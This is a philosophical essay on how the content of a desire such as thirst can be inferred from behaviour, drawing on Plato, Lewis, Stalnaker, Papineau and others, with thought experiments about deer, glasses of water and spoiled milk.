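# What a desire is for: inferring its content from behaviour

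## What a thirsty agent might want

A thirsty deer that drinks from a stream might want to swallow water, to have water inside its body, or only to be rid of a dry, nagging feeling. Saying that it wants water leaves open which of these it wants. Drinking from the stream achieves all three at once, so nobody can tell which one the deer is after by watching it drink.

The *content* of a desire is what the desire is for, and its *satisfaction condition* is what must be the case for the desire to be satisfied. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, describes the standard view among philosophers, on which a desire that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so, and calls that view purely semantic. On this view, satisfaction does not depend on what the person feels or knows. If a hospital patient wants water in her body and is getting it through a drip that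 she thinks is a painkiller, her desire is satisfied even though she doesn't know it.

A desire goes *extinct* when it stops influencing behaviour, whether or not anything has satisfied it. In Plutarch's *Quaestiones Convivales*, an ancient collection of dinner-table conversations, a physician named Philo remarks that people who fall asleep thirsty lose their thirst without drinking, and that feverish patients lose theirs when the fever subsides. They got what they wanted if they wanted the feeling to stop, but not if they wanted to drink. A desire can also be satisfied without going extinct. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, describes an insatiable desire to eat that persists while the person is eating. Shaw also notes that in everyday speech a "satisfied" appetite is often one that has ended through the body's normal process of satiation. That usage makes it easy to infer what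 a thirst was for from how it ended, and some philosophers have defended this inference as a theory of content.

*Felt satisfaction* is the relief or pleasure an agent feels. An agent can feel it even when the satisfaction condition isn't met. For example, swilling cool water and spitting it out may feel wonderful to someone who wanted water in their body.

A desire is *intrinsic* if the agent wants something for itself and *instrumental* if the agent wants it as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if the agent wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, so a person can want a drink both for itself and for its effects.

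Five candidates cover most of what people have taken thirst to be a desire for:

- to drink;
- to be filled with water;
- for the feeling of thirst to stop;
- to have the pleasure of drinking;
- to have the body's water balance restored.

An agent could have several of these desires in a chain. For example, it might want to drink in order to be filled, and to be filled in order to stop feeling thirsty. It is hard to tell which of the five it wants intrinsically.

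### Plato's two answers

Plato gave two of these answers in different dialogues. In book IV of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates, the main speaker, says that thirst in itself is for drink, not for a large or small drink, or a good or bad one. He needs this claim for his argument that the soul has parts. Some thirsty people refuse to drink. (Shorey suggests as an example Sir Philip Sidney, who passed the cup to a wounded comrade.) Socrates explains this by supposing that one part of the soul pulls them towards the drink while another holds them back.

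Duncombe explains in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument, Republic IV 436B9–439C9* that the argument works only if the thirst and the refusal are both described as directed simply at drink. Socrates relies on the principle that a single thing cannot act in opposite ways at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. If the thirst were for drink but the refusal were of drink seen as harmful, the two would have different objects. They would not strictly conflict, so the argument would not show that the soul has parts.

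Scholars dispute how much Plato meant by leaving "good" out. On the traditional reading that Duncombe reports, a thirsty person can want a drink without thinking it good in any way. Revisionists reply that thirst is for drink by definition, and that this is compatible with every actual thirsty person wanting the drink as something good. Vogt (2017), in *Plato on Hunger and Thirst*, proposes that desires have an unqualified and a qualified dimension, both psychologically real, so someone thirsty for a hot drink is also simply thirsty. A familiar example is being hungry without knowing which food one wants.

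The other answer comes in the *Philebus* (in a 1925 translation), where Socrates asks what hunger, thirst and the like have in common. Protarchus agrees that to be thirsty is to be empty. Asked whether thirst is a desire for drink or for being filled with drink, he replies, "Of being filled, I suppose." Socrates argues that an empty man desires the opposite of his present condition and, since he cannot perceive a fullness he lacks, must grasp it through memory. He infers that all desire belongs to the soul, since the body is merely empty. This content is demanding, because an animal can want to be filled only if it can somehow represent being full, and Protarchus grants that someone empty for the first time could not.

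Ganson (2001), in *Appetitive Desire in Later Plato*, reads this brief exchange as an explicit rejection of the *Republic*'s account, and thinks the question about a common name shows Plato's motive. In the *Republic*, the appetites have no common aim. Thirst is for drink, hunger is for food, and Plato's examples also include the love of money and one man's urge to look at corpses. Two appetites might therefore conflict in the way that is supposed to divide the soul, and Plato could not be sure that the soul has only three parts. If thirst is for filling, however, it has the same structure as hunger. In both, the animal senses a painful departure from the body's natural state, the pain triggers a memory of the opposite change, which was pleasant, and the animal desires that change.

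This account of the motive is persuasive, because Socrates does raise the question of unity immediately beforehand. It's less clear that the two dialogues directly contradict each other. The *Republic* passage is meant to keep "good" out of the content of thirst, and describing thirst as a desire "to be filled with drink" does that equally well.

Ganson distinguishes between what an appetite seeks, from the agent's point of view, and what it serves. The thirsty person seeks the filling as something pleasant, while the appetite serves the health of the body, which is the purpose of the gods who, in Plato's story, designed human beings. The person need not know of this purpose, and Ganson compares the appetitive part of the soul to a watchdog that signals trouble without knowing what its signals are for. The *Philebus* is therefore a source for the idea that a thirsty person wants the pleasure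 of drinking, as well as for the idea that they want filling. On Ganson's reading, thirst also achieves bodily balance, but nobody desires that balance as such.

An old objection to including pleasure in the content of the desire is that the pleasure of drinking seems to come from getting what one wanted, so one must have wanted something else first. Ganson answers a version of this objection from the philosopher N. J. H. Dent, who argued that hunger cannot be a desire for sensory pleasure because an interest in seasoning and sweets goes well beyond hunger. Ganson replies that the relevant pleasures are those of the abdomen, not the tongue. This reply leaves the pleasure view possible but doesn't show that it is true, and Ganson's evidence that such pleasures exist is an appeal to what it feels like to become full.

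In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen argues for the simplest answer, that hunger is an underived desire to eat, and says that much of his case carries over to thirst. He challenges the idea that we eat to end an unpleasant feeling by imagining an organism that is always hungry and eats constantly, much as it breathes. Hunger moves it to eat even though eating never makes it less hungry. A defender of the relief view could reply that this isn't ordinary hunger, but Matthen sees no reason to think so. He also gives two reasons to doubt that hunger is a desire for bodily balance. First, his dog eats without knowing that food will restore its energy balance. Second, eating is rewarding immediately, whereas blood sugar recovers only after a delay, so the recovery is unlikely to be the reward from which an animal learns where to find food.

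### Four cases that pull the candidates apart

At the stream, all five conditions come true within a short time, so telling the candidates apart requires situations in which only some of them come true. The table gives four, and physiologists have set up similar ones with live animals. In the salt-water case, the water is so salty that drinking it leaves the agent with less usable water than before. In the second case, the agent swallows normally but the water runs out through an opening in the gullet. In the last, the drug does not change the body's shortage of water. Each cell shows whether the agent has got what it wanted.

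| Content of the thirst | Drinking salt water | Drinking water that never reaches the stomach | Water put straight into the stomach | A drug that removes only the feeling of thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To drink | Yes if any liquid will do; no if the desire is to drink fresh water | Yes if swallowing is enough; no if a drink has to arrive in the stomach | No | No |
| To be filled with water | Yes if a stomach full of salt water counts; no if the water must replenish dry tissue | No | Yes, unless the filling has to come about by drinking | No |
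| For the feeling of thirst to stop | No, unless a brief pause counts | Yes if the feeling stops and a temporary stop counts; otherwise no | Yes, once the feeling stops | Yes, for as long as the drug works |
| To have the pleasure of drinking | Only if the agent enjoys it | Yes if the pleasure is in the mouth and throat; no if it is in the filling | No, unless the pleasure of being filled counts by itself | No |
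| To have the body's water balance restored | No | No | Yes, once the body has absorbed enough | No |

Whether sea water satisfies thirst depends on how we describe what thirst is for. Read literally, the *Republic*'s "just drink" includes sea water, so a castaway who swallows some gets what his thirst was for, even if he regrets it. Most people would say that he wanted fresh water. On Vogt's reading both can be right, because his plain thirst is satisfied while his thirst for fresh water is not. If thirst is for filling, the answer likewise depends on what "filling" means. Elsewhere in the *Philebus*, Plato has Socrates speak of moisture filling what was dried up, and a stomach full of sea water doesn't meet that standard. But the closer "filling" comes to meaning replenishing the tissues, the harder it is to distinguish from restoring the water balance.

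The opening in the gullet makes it unclear what counts as drinking. An observer who sees the deer's throat moving will say that it is drinking, but one who sees the puddle underneath may hesitate. People have never had to settle this in ordinary speech, because what ordinary drinkers swallow stays in the body. The stomach tube raises a similar problem for "being filled". Ganson's formula for Plato's later view is the filling *caused by drink*. If "caused by drink" is part of the desire's content, water through a tube doesn't satisfy the thirst, even though it leaves the agent just as full.

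If a thirsty agent wants the feeling of thirst to stop, we have to say how long it must stop for the desire to be satisfied. It can't be forever, since thirst always returns. A second's relief after a gulp of sea water seems too short and an afternoon seems long enough, but the phrase "for the feeling to stop" doesn't specify the minimum.

The drug looks like the clearest case, because it satisfies only the desire for the feeling to stop. But Matthen holds that to feel hungry is to be hungry, and if the same is true of thirst, a drug that removes the feeling also removes the desire. Thirst, understood as a desire for the feeling to stop, would then be a desire for its own end, which is odd. Defenders of this candidate would do better to choose a sensation that accompanies the desire, such as a dry mouth, which Matthen treats as distinct from thirst.

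None of these answers is a prediction about what the animal will do. If the feeling of thirst was what set the deer moving, a deer on the drug might walk past the stream whichever of the five contents its thirst had. This would be evidence of extinction, but a desire with any of four of those contents would still be unsatisfied.

### Drinking for some other end

Sometimes the drinker isn't thirsty. A woman with a headache drinks half a glass of water to get a tablet down. Her desire to drink is instrumental. If the tablet sticks in her throat, she has satisfied that desire but hasn't achieved her purpose in drinking. Orange juice would have worked as well, and so would swallowing the tablet dry, if she could manage it.

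Or take a guest who accepts a third cup of tea to please his host. Shaw gives eating to please one's host as an example of a desire to eat that isn't an appetite, and the same holds for drinking tea. If the host actually wants everyone to go home, drinking the tea doesn't get the guest what he wanted. Another guest drinks because accepting what is offered is part of being polite. His drinking is itself a polite act, so it is not quite a means to politeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *realizer* desire, meaning a desire for something that would count as an instance of what the agent wants intrinsically.

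Films of the patient, the two guests and a thirsty person drinking could look exactly alike. We can usually ask people what they want, but the deer can't answer. Even if a thirsty person says "I want some water", that answer is consistent with all five candidates.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose someone has watched the deer for years and still cannot say which of the five candidates it wants. One possible explanation is *underdetermination*, where the deer's thirst has one definite content but the evidence so far fits the others as well. The other is *indeterminacy*, where no fact settles which of several contents the thirst has, so even an observer who knew everything about the deer could not name the right one.

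In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Nora desires tea, and she might possess a cup without drinking it, or might drink it, soon or someday. The article holds that there is a fact about which of these would satisfy her, and suggests the same for an owl that desires a vole. For a choice as coarse as owning tea or drinking it, that is hard to deny. But the article also reports the worry that Nora might protest, when handed her tea, that she hadn't wanted it stale or laced with arsenic. It is harder to believe that the owl's desire already settles every question of that kind. Indeterminacy may also be partial. It could be a fact that the deer does not want what the drug provides, while there is no fact about whether the water it wants must reach its stomach.

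Functionalists think a desire is an internal state that plays a certain causal role, so something inside the deer might determine what it wants even when its visible behaviour doesn't. Interpretationists think a desire is a state of the whole organism, which the organism has because its behaviour makes it legitimate to interpret it that way. If two interpretations fit everything the deer does and would do equally well, it is hard to see what else could make one of them correct on this view.

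The difference matters for experiments. If the content of thirst is underdetermined, we need a better test, and separating swallowing from having a full stomach is a sensible place to start. If it is indeterminate, the same test may mislead. A deer that has always swallowed water, filled its stomach and felt relief together may never have wanted one of these rather than another. Once an experimenter separates them, the deer's choices could reflect a preference it formed during the experiment.

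## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many desires

A deer's trip to the stream can fit many desires for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. The deer acts on what it believes as well as what it wants, the trip gives it several things it might want at once, and it may want some of them only as a means to others. Watching the deer in new situations can help with all three problems, but only if the observer already assumes something about what the deer believes.

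### Beliefs and desires trade off

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains desire through action. In its simplest form, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. This would mean that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so many defenders add belief to the definition: an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to bring that thing about. A deer that wants water and believes there is a stream behind the trees will head for the trees, unless something else matters to it more.

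Critics object that the theory attributes desires to people who don't have them and rules out some real desires. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. The theory implies that he wants to double-fault, but he doesn't. As a possible case of a desire the theory rules out, *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) considers a parent who wants her child to pass exams without her help. The theory implies that the parent is disposed to step in, which would prevent what she wants. One reply is that she does have this disposition, though a reasonable parent is unlikely to act on it.

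These disputes are about what it takes to have a desire. An observer who accepts the theory still has trouble finding out what the desire is for, because the theory refers to what the agent believes. To learn what the deer wants, the observer must know what it expects its actions to achieve. But the deer can't say, and the observer can work out its expectations from its actions only by assuming what it wants. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) describes the general problem that almost any beliefs will fit an agent's behaviour if we adjust the desires to match, and almost any desires will fit if we adjust the beliefs. Some philosophers try to break this circle by looking at what reinforces the behaviour.

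A small example shows how exact the trade-off can be. An agent faces two opaque glasses. Exactly one holds water and the other holds some other liquid. The agent takes the left glass. Here are two explanations:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, for the agent, that the left glass holds water | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of water to the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the other liquid | 0 | 1 |
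| Expected value of taking the left glass | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Expected value of taking the right glass | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

On Reading A the agent wants water and thinks the water is on the left, while on Reading B it wants the other liquid and thinks that liquid is on the left. Finding out how much the agent would give up to have the left glass rather than the right doesn't distinguish the readings, because the gap is 0.8 on both.

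In general, if *p* is the agent's probability that the left glass holds water, *w* the value of water and *o* the value of the other liquid, the expected value of the left glass exceeds that of the right by (2*p* − 1)(*w* − *o*). Taking the left glass shows only that this product isn't negative. Both factors can be positive, as on Reading A, or both negative, as on Reading B. A third agent might have a *p* of only 0.7 but care twice as much about water, and the difference would again be 0.8.

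Reading B is Reading A with "water" and "the other liquid" swapped in both the belief and the desire. Papineau describes such swaps in general in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. Suppose all we know about content is that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. Any assignment of contents that fits this rule will still fit it after we permute the things that the beliefs and desires are about, as long as we permute them the same way for both. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. Similarly, in machine learning, one policy fits many pairs of a reward function and a planning method.

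We can try to distinguish Readings A and B by changing what the agent knows. We empty the glasses and pour water into the right one while the agent watches. On Reading A it should now switch to the right glass, and on Reading B it should stay with the left. But switching wouldn't prove that the agent wants water, because the test assumes that it takes the pouring as evidence of where the water is. On Reading C, the agent wants the other liquid and treats the sight of water going into a glass as a sign that the glass holds something else, so it switches too. Letting it taste the water doesn't settle the matter either, because it might take a watery taste as a further sign that the liquid isn't water.

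Rescues like these are always available, however desperate they look. The philosopher David Lewis sets out a general argument for this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), using a simplified model. An interpretation of an agent assigns a probability and a value to every possible world. It fits if, whatever evidence the agent received, the agent would do something that the interpretation ranks at least as high as any alternative. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the agent's evidence and behaviour are the same in both. Within a group of equivalent worlds, only the total probability and the probability-weighted average value affect fit. We can therefore swap the probabilities and values between two equivalent worlds without changing any choice.

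Suppose a doe will never again see her grown fawn. Consider two possible worlds, one where the fawn thrives and one where it dies, in which everything she perceives and does is the same. A sensible interpretation might give the first world a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of −5. If we swap the two pairs of numbers, the doe thinks her fawn is more likely dead than alive, and prefers it dead. The total probability of the two worlds is still 0.3 and their probability-weighted average value is still 5, so this perverse interpretation predicts the same behaviour.

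Lewis called his simplifications "dire" because they left out several things, including intentions and changes in basic values, but he guessed that his conclusion would hold without those simplifications. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) stresses that the test of fit covers how the agent *would* behave given any sequence of evidence. So both interpretations of the doe would still fit even after an observer had run every possible experiment on her.

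### Outcomes that always arrive together

Suppose we know the deer's beliefs. It correctly expects drinking to fill its stomach and end the feeling of thirst. As long as every option gives it both results or neither, its choices depend only on the combined value of the two results. If that value is 1, a full stomach might be worth 1 and relief nothing, or the reverse, or each might be worth a half. We can't find out which by watching more visits to the stream, or by watching the deer choose between a near stream and a far one, which shows only how far it will walk to get both results.

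Saying that the deer wants everything its drinking brings about doesn't solve the problem, because drinking also muddies the bank every time, and the deer doesn't want that. Papineau points out that acting on a desire has unintended consequences as well as the intended one. If all of them counted, the desire would be for a long disjunction of its real object and the by-products, a disease he calls "disjunctivitis".

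An option that provides one result without the other, such as water through a stomach tube, helps an observer tell whether a deer wants to swallow water or fill its stomach. But the deer has to know that the option provides only one of them. Suppose an operation has left an opening in the deer's gullet, and the water it swallows runs out. The first time it drinks after the operation, it presumably expects the water to fill its stomach as usual. Its choices begin to show which result it wants only after it has learned that this no longer happens, so the observer needs some idea of how quickly it learns.

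Some desires differ in content in ways that no choice can reveal. Lewis compares an ordinary desire for long life with a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. For an animal born on a Tuesday, a long life would satisfy both desires, so nobody can offer it a choice between them.

Economists face a related difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices, a method known as *revealed preference*. If a shopper takes tea when she could have had coffee, the economist concludes that she ranks tea at least as high. But the tea may also have been the nearer cup, or the cheaper one. The ranking applies only to the options as the economist has described them, and her choices don't determine that description. If she takes coffee the next day, she looks inconsistent, unless the options were really "tea on a cold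 day" and "coffee on a warm day". Any series of choices is consistent if the options are described finely enough, so the economist has to decide which differences matter to her before inferring a ranking from her choices. The deer's choice can likewise be described as "drinking rather than standing in the shade" or "being filled rather than staying empty", and each description already favours a different candidate for what it desires.

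### Where a chain of means and ends stops

An agent may be indifferent to a by-product of its action, such as getting muddy, but it wants both its end and each means it takes to that end. Suppose one deer wants only to drink, while another wants to drink in order to be full. Both walk to the stream, and they will continue to behave alike as long as the second believes that drinking will fill it.

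An experimenter can try to tell these desires apart by breaking a link in the chain. Once a deer learns that drinking no longer fills it, it should stop if it drank only to be filled, and carry on if it drank for drinking's sake. But a deer that carries on may be drinking out of habit, or may not yet have grasped the change. A deer that stops might still enjoy drinking for its own sake, but not enough to make the walk worthwhile. Stopping also doesn't show which later effect the deer wanted. It could be the filling, the relief or the restored water balance, and each would need its own test.

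Papineau uses behaviour in this way to infer that people have short-term desires which don't depend on a further goal of passing on their genes. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to pass on their genes, which could suggest that people eat, keep warm and have sex as a means to that end. But people go on eating chocolate after they have learned that it makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive success. The inference is a good one because they know that eating chocolate doesn't serve the supposed goal. An experimenter couldn't run the same test on a deer, which has no beliefs about genes to correct.

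### Charity towards the agent

Most philosophers respond by looking for further rules about which beliefs and desires an agent can have. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks us to imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He wants to know how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how a real investigator would proceed.

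Lewis proposes six principles for interpreting Karl. Four concern Karl's language, so they don't apply to a deer. Under the fifth, the principle of rationalization, we should give Karl beliefs and desires on which his actual behaviour has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest. Readings A and B both satisfy this principle. The sixth is the principle of charity, which Lewis discusses in Donald Davidson's version. Davidson would look for an interpretation on which Karl is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by our own standards.

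Suppose one glass holds water and the other holds vinegar. If the water is in the left glass, Davidson's principle favours Reading A, which gives the agent a true belief about the glasses and a sensible desire. If the water is in the right glass, the principle gives some support to each reading, because Reading A gives the agent a false belief but a sensible desire, while Reading B gives it a true belief but an odd desire for vinegar.

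On Lewis's improved version, the best interpretation depends on what the agent had reason to believe. If somebody had wrongly labelled the left glass "water", Reading A would be the better interpretation, because we would have made the same mistake. If the agent had no evidence, it would be absurdly confident on either reading. A more charitable interpretation is that it thought the chances were even, didn't mind which glass it took, and happened to take the left.

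The principle of charity does less to narrow the five candidates for what a thirsty animal wants. Lewis would have us ask what we would want in the deer's place, but people who know what thirst is like disagree about that. The principle does count against some means-end chains. Like Matthen's dog, the deer seems to have had no reason to believe that its body has a balance to restore, so it is unlikely to drink in order to restore it. The drink itself, the pleasure and the end of the thirsty feeling fare better, as does being filled, provided the deer has noticed itself filling up before.

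Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy is likely when no interpretation satisfies the principles perfectly and several come about equally close. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and a castaway gulping sea water that he knows will make him worse may be another. But Lewis refused to believe that two different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two, he said, that would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it except that he found the alternative far less credible. His view implies that if the known constraints don't settle what the deer's thirst is for, we should keep looking for others.

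### Natural properties

In *New Work*, Lewis holds that charity must include a presumption that people's beliefs and desires have fairly natural contents. Natural properties group things that really are alike, unlike gerrymandered properties such as *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. On his view, we should presume that people believe emeralds are green, not grue, and that they want long life without any clause about Mondays. Lewis treats this naturalness as part of what makes something the content of a belief or desire, rather than as a discovery about human psychology.

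Lewis applies the idea to a pupil doing sums. She intends to add, not to "quadd", where quadding gives the same answers as adding for small numbers but always gives 5 once a number passes some limit. She may never have met a number that large, in which case nothing in her behaviour favours adding over quadding. Lewis replies that her behaviour doesn't need to, because adding is the default interpretation and only quadding would need positive evidence.

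For the two glasses, the presumption rules out an agent that wants water if the water is on the left but the other liquid if the water is on the right. Such an agent would take the left glass whatever it believed. But Readings A and B both remain possible, since water and vinegar are equally natural things to want. This supports Stalnaker's general objection. We can require the words of a language to stand for natural properties, but it isn't clear what that requirement applies to when we have only a pattern of behaviour to interpret, and the trade-off between belief and desire doesn't depend on strange properties anyway.

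Elliott replies on Lewis's behalf that naturalness was only one of several limits Lewis set. Others concern which hypotheses an agent can find plausible before it has any evidence, and which basic desires are intelligible. Lewis's example of an unintelligible basic desire is a craving for a saucer of mud. These limits count against Reading C, whose agent learns from experience backwards. They count against Reading B only if no one could intelligibly want the other liquid, so they would not rule out a desire for vinegar, which people do drink.

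None of the limits rules out any of the five candidates, since all five are intelligible and none contains an arbitrary condition, such as one about Mondays. Ranking them by naturalness doesn't seem to help either. If natural properties are the ones closest to physics, having water in the body may rank above having the pleasure of drinking, but it would be strange to conclude from the chemistry of water that the deer doesn't drink for pleasure.

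### What normally causes the belief

Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) offers a way out of the circle that depends less on what we find reasonable. His account defines desire and belief partly by the actions they lead to. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. These definitions alone are still circular, so the account also ties belief to its causes. A belief that the water is on the left is a state that the agent would be in, under optimal conditions, only if the water were on the left, and because it was.

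Suppose we watch the agent many times, and it reaches left after water has gone into the left glass and right after water has gone into the right. The inner state that sends it left normally arises because the water is on the left, so that state is a belief that the water is on the left. Now *p* is above one half, and if the agent takes the left glass for a reason, *w* must be greater than *o*, which is Reading A. An agent that regularly reached for the glass without the water would count as wanting the other liquid. Such regular behaviour seems a better reason for ascribing a desire than our own preference between the liquids.

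The weak point is the phrase "optimal conditions", because a defender of Reading C can say that the agent's conditions have never been optimal and that it has always misread the glasses. Ruling this out requires saying which conditions are optimal without first deciding what the agent's inner states are about.

Even if that problem has a solution, knowing what the deer believes doesn't settle which part of the package it wants. Its state at the bank may reliably indicate that there is water ahead, and it may have learned that drinking will bring fullness and relief. All of this is compatible with each candidate desire. Stalnaker discusses a thirsty Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that comes into existence by accident and has no past. He thinks we may treat this creature, as a courtesy, as one of us, and that what it wants to drink is water. That identifies the substance the desire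 concerns, but not whether Swampman wants the swallowing, the fullness or the relief.

### The intentional stance

On Daniel Dennett's view, as Papineau describes it, we take up the *intentional stance* when we explain what someone does by their beliefs and desires. We treat the behaviour as appropriate to the agent's needs and surroundings, without making any claim about the internal mechanism that produces it. Evolution gives us reason to expect this to work, because animals whose behaviour didn't serve their welfare would have died out.

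If the agent is short of water and the left glass holds water, the stance supports Reading A, on which the agent sees what it needs and takes it. If the left glass holds vinegar, the agent has acted inappropriately, and the stance is less help in deciding whether its beliefs or its desires are at fault. At the stream, drinking is appropriate for a dehydrated deer whichever of the five contents its thirst has.

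Papineau's main criticism explains why. He imagines "super-rational" beings whose only desire is to pass on their genes and who work out what to do from that. Insects are at the other extreme, with fixed routines that they can hardly adjust to new information. Humans come in between, with short-term desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. All three act more or less appropriately, so we can't tell what an animal desires just from the fact that it behaves appropriately. We learn that from cases where its behaviour stops serving its needs, as with the chocolate. Papineau also objects that natural selection can't have shaped beliefs and desires if they are only a way of describing appropriate behaviour. This matters to him because he wants selection to explain their content, but it need not trouble someone who doesn't share his theory.

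### When all the behaviour is in

A more radical response, associated with W. V. Quine, is that once we know the behavioural facts, there is nothing more to know. Like interpretationism, this rules out any hidden fact that could make one of two equally good interpretations the correct one. Quine warned against the "myth of the museum". Lewis endorses the warning and explains the myth as the assumption that our minds and words have definite relations to their contents, and that this needs no explanation.

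Elliott makes the radical view easier to accept by comparing desires to temperatures. On Lewis's theory, contents are labels that we attach to inner states to keep track of what those states do, much as we attach numbers to temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit attach different numbers to the same temperature, and it would be silly to ask which number it really is. Perhaps "wants to drink" and "wants to be filled" are likewise two labels for one state.

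Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, so he was not a behaviourist. In remarks that Elliott quotes, he calls himself a "robust realist" about them. On his view, a state is a desire for fame because of the role it typically plays in creatures of that kind, so an unusual individual can be in that state without acting accordingly. By the same reasoning, a paralysed deer can be thirsty because it is in the state that sends other deer to the stream. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he had earlier posed the problem too individualistically, as if the facts about Karl alone had to settle what Karl wants.

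This reply shows that the facts about a desire can go beyond one animal's behaviour, but not that they pick out a single content. In other deer too, the state typically leads to drinking, fullness and relief together. The comparison with temperature is also imperfect. Celsius and Fahrenheit always give the same answer about which of two days was hotter, but whether the deer with the opening in its gullet got what it wanted depends on whether its desire was to drink or to be filled. If no fact decides between those contents, then no fact settles whether the deer got what it wanted. Lewis might not have minded. According to Elliott, he thought that everyday psychology exists to explain and predict everyday behaviour, and that it gives few definite answers about unusual cases.

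## What a satisfaction condition is and how exact it must be

On the standard view, a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is the case. Here *p* is a *proposition*, a way things could be, such as that the deer drinks. Beliefs also have propositions as their contents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that the two differ in their *direction of fit*: a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. Apart from this difference, satisfaction looks very much like truth. Dennis Stampe called it "truth by a different name", a claim that *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) tries to refute.

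On the standard view, we can treat the content of a desire as the set of all possible situations, however unlikely, that satisfy it. Two desires then differ in content if even one possible situation satisfies one but not the other.

Every ordinary drink from a stream satisfies both the desire to drink and the desire to be filled with water. If an animal has an opening in its gullet that drains the water before it reaches the stomach, drinking satisfies only the first desire (counting swallowing as drinking). Water delivered through a stomach tube satisfies only the second. A deer that never meets an experimenter may never satisfy one desire without the other, but the two desires are still different.

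This way of describing contents is demanding because it requires saying, for every possible situation, whether the desire would be satisfied. Even the time is hard to specify. Philosophers usually take propositions to be true or false once and for all, so the content of a desire to eat should include a time. But Shaw points out that a hungry man, Tom, needn't want to eat at any particular time. He also doesn't merely want to eat at some time or other, since lunch next year would satisfy that. Shaw mentions the possible solution that the desire refers to itself, so that Tom wants to eat while he still has this very desire.

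### Millie and the spoiled milk

Grant and Phillips-Brown imagine Millie eating a chocolate chip cookie. She says she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the fridge is spoiled. Nothing prevents her from getting to the fridge, but she doesn't drink the milk. It seems true both that she wants to drink milk and that drinking the spoiled milk wouldn't give her what she wants.

This is the problem of *underspecification*. Fara illustrates it in *Specifying Desires* with Fiona, who says she wants to catch a fish. She means one big enough for a meal, so a minnow wouldn't satisfy her. William Lycan argues for the same conclusion from similar cases. Grant and Phillips-Brown note that both arguments rely on intuitions about when people get what they want, and that not everyone shares those intuitions. Someone could insist that the spoiled milk would satisfy Millie's desire even though it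 would disgust her.

Grant and Phillips-Brown therefore argue from what Millie is disposed to do:

1. If Millie has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations in which she drinks milk, she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk.
2. She believes that going to the fridge would result in her drinking milk, and she isn't disposed to do it.
3. So she has no desire that is satisfied in exactly those situations.
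4. But she does want to drink milk.

If all this is right, a person can want *p* without having any desire that just any way of bringing about *p* would satisfy.

The word "exactly" in the first step matters because we can work out what someone is disposed to do only from the whole group of situations that satisfy her desire, with nothing added or left out. Suppose Millie's desire is satisfied in exactly the situations in which she drinks fresh milk. All of those are also situations in which she either drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle, but she isn't disposed to do whatever would bring about one or the other. Her desire is also satisfied in every situation in which she drinks fresh milk and poisons her mother, but she isn't disposed to bring that about either.

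Someone might object to the second step that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but other desires, such as not wanting to be sick, keep her from doing so. Many desires work like this. Grant and Phillips-Brown's example is Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche but also wants to avoid financial ruin. They reply that Portia sees something attractive in the car, while Millie sees nothing attractive in sour, lumpy milk.

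That reply depends on a judgement about Millie's tastes, and her disgust makes it hard to tell whether she has a disposition that something else is blocking. Their other example, Trina, is more convincing. Her neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, and she wants a tree planted by the end of the day to hide it. The only trees she can get are bonsais. If someone offers to plant one for her, at no cost or trouble to her, she doesn't mind either way. No contrary desire stops her from accepting, so the natural explanation is that a bonsai wouldn't satisfy her at all.

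One could also object to the first step that people are disposed to seek felt satisfaction, not to satisfy each of their desires. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the example of someone who works to make their name live on after death. This person takes no pleasure in merely trying, doesn't expect to know of any success while alive, and will feel nothing once dead, so they can't be working for felt satisfaction.

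Feelings can still be part of what someone wants. Ingmar Persson describes a man who wants to sign another insurance policy only to calm his neurotic sense of insecurity, and who then signs one without realising it. Farokhi Kakesh replies that the man wanted to sign a policy *and be aware of it*, so the standard view correctly implies that his desire isn't satisfied. It may be simpler to say that he had an instrumental desire to sign, which was satisfied, and an intrinsic desire to feel secure, which wasn't. On either account, the content of a desire can include feelings, so the standard view is compatible with a thirst for relief or pleasure.

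If Grant and Phillips-Brown are right, we also have to revise the popular theory that an agent who wants something is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. Millie is a counterexample. They keep the theory's claim that agents are disposed to satisfy their desires, but reject its claim that the words after "wants" give the conditions under which a desire is satisfied.

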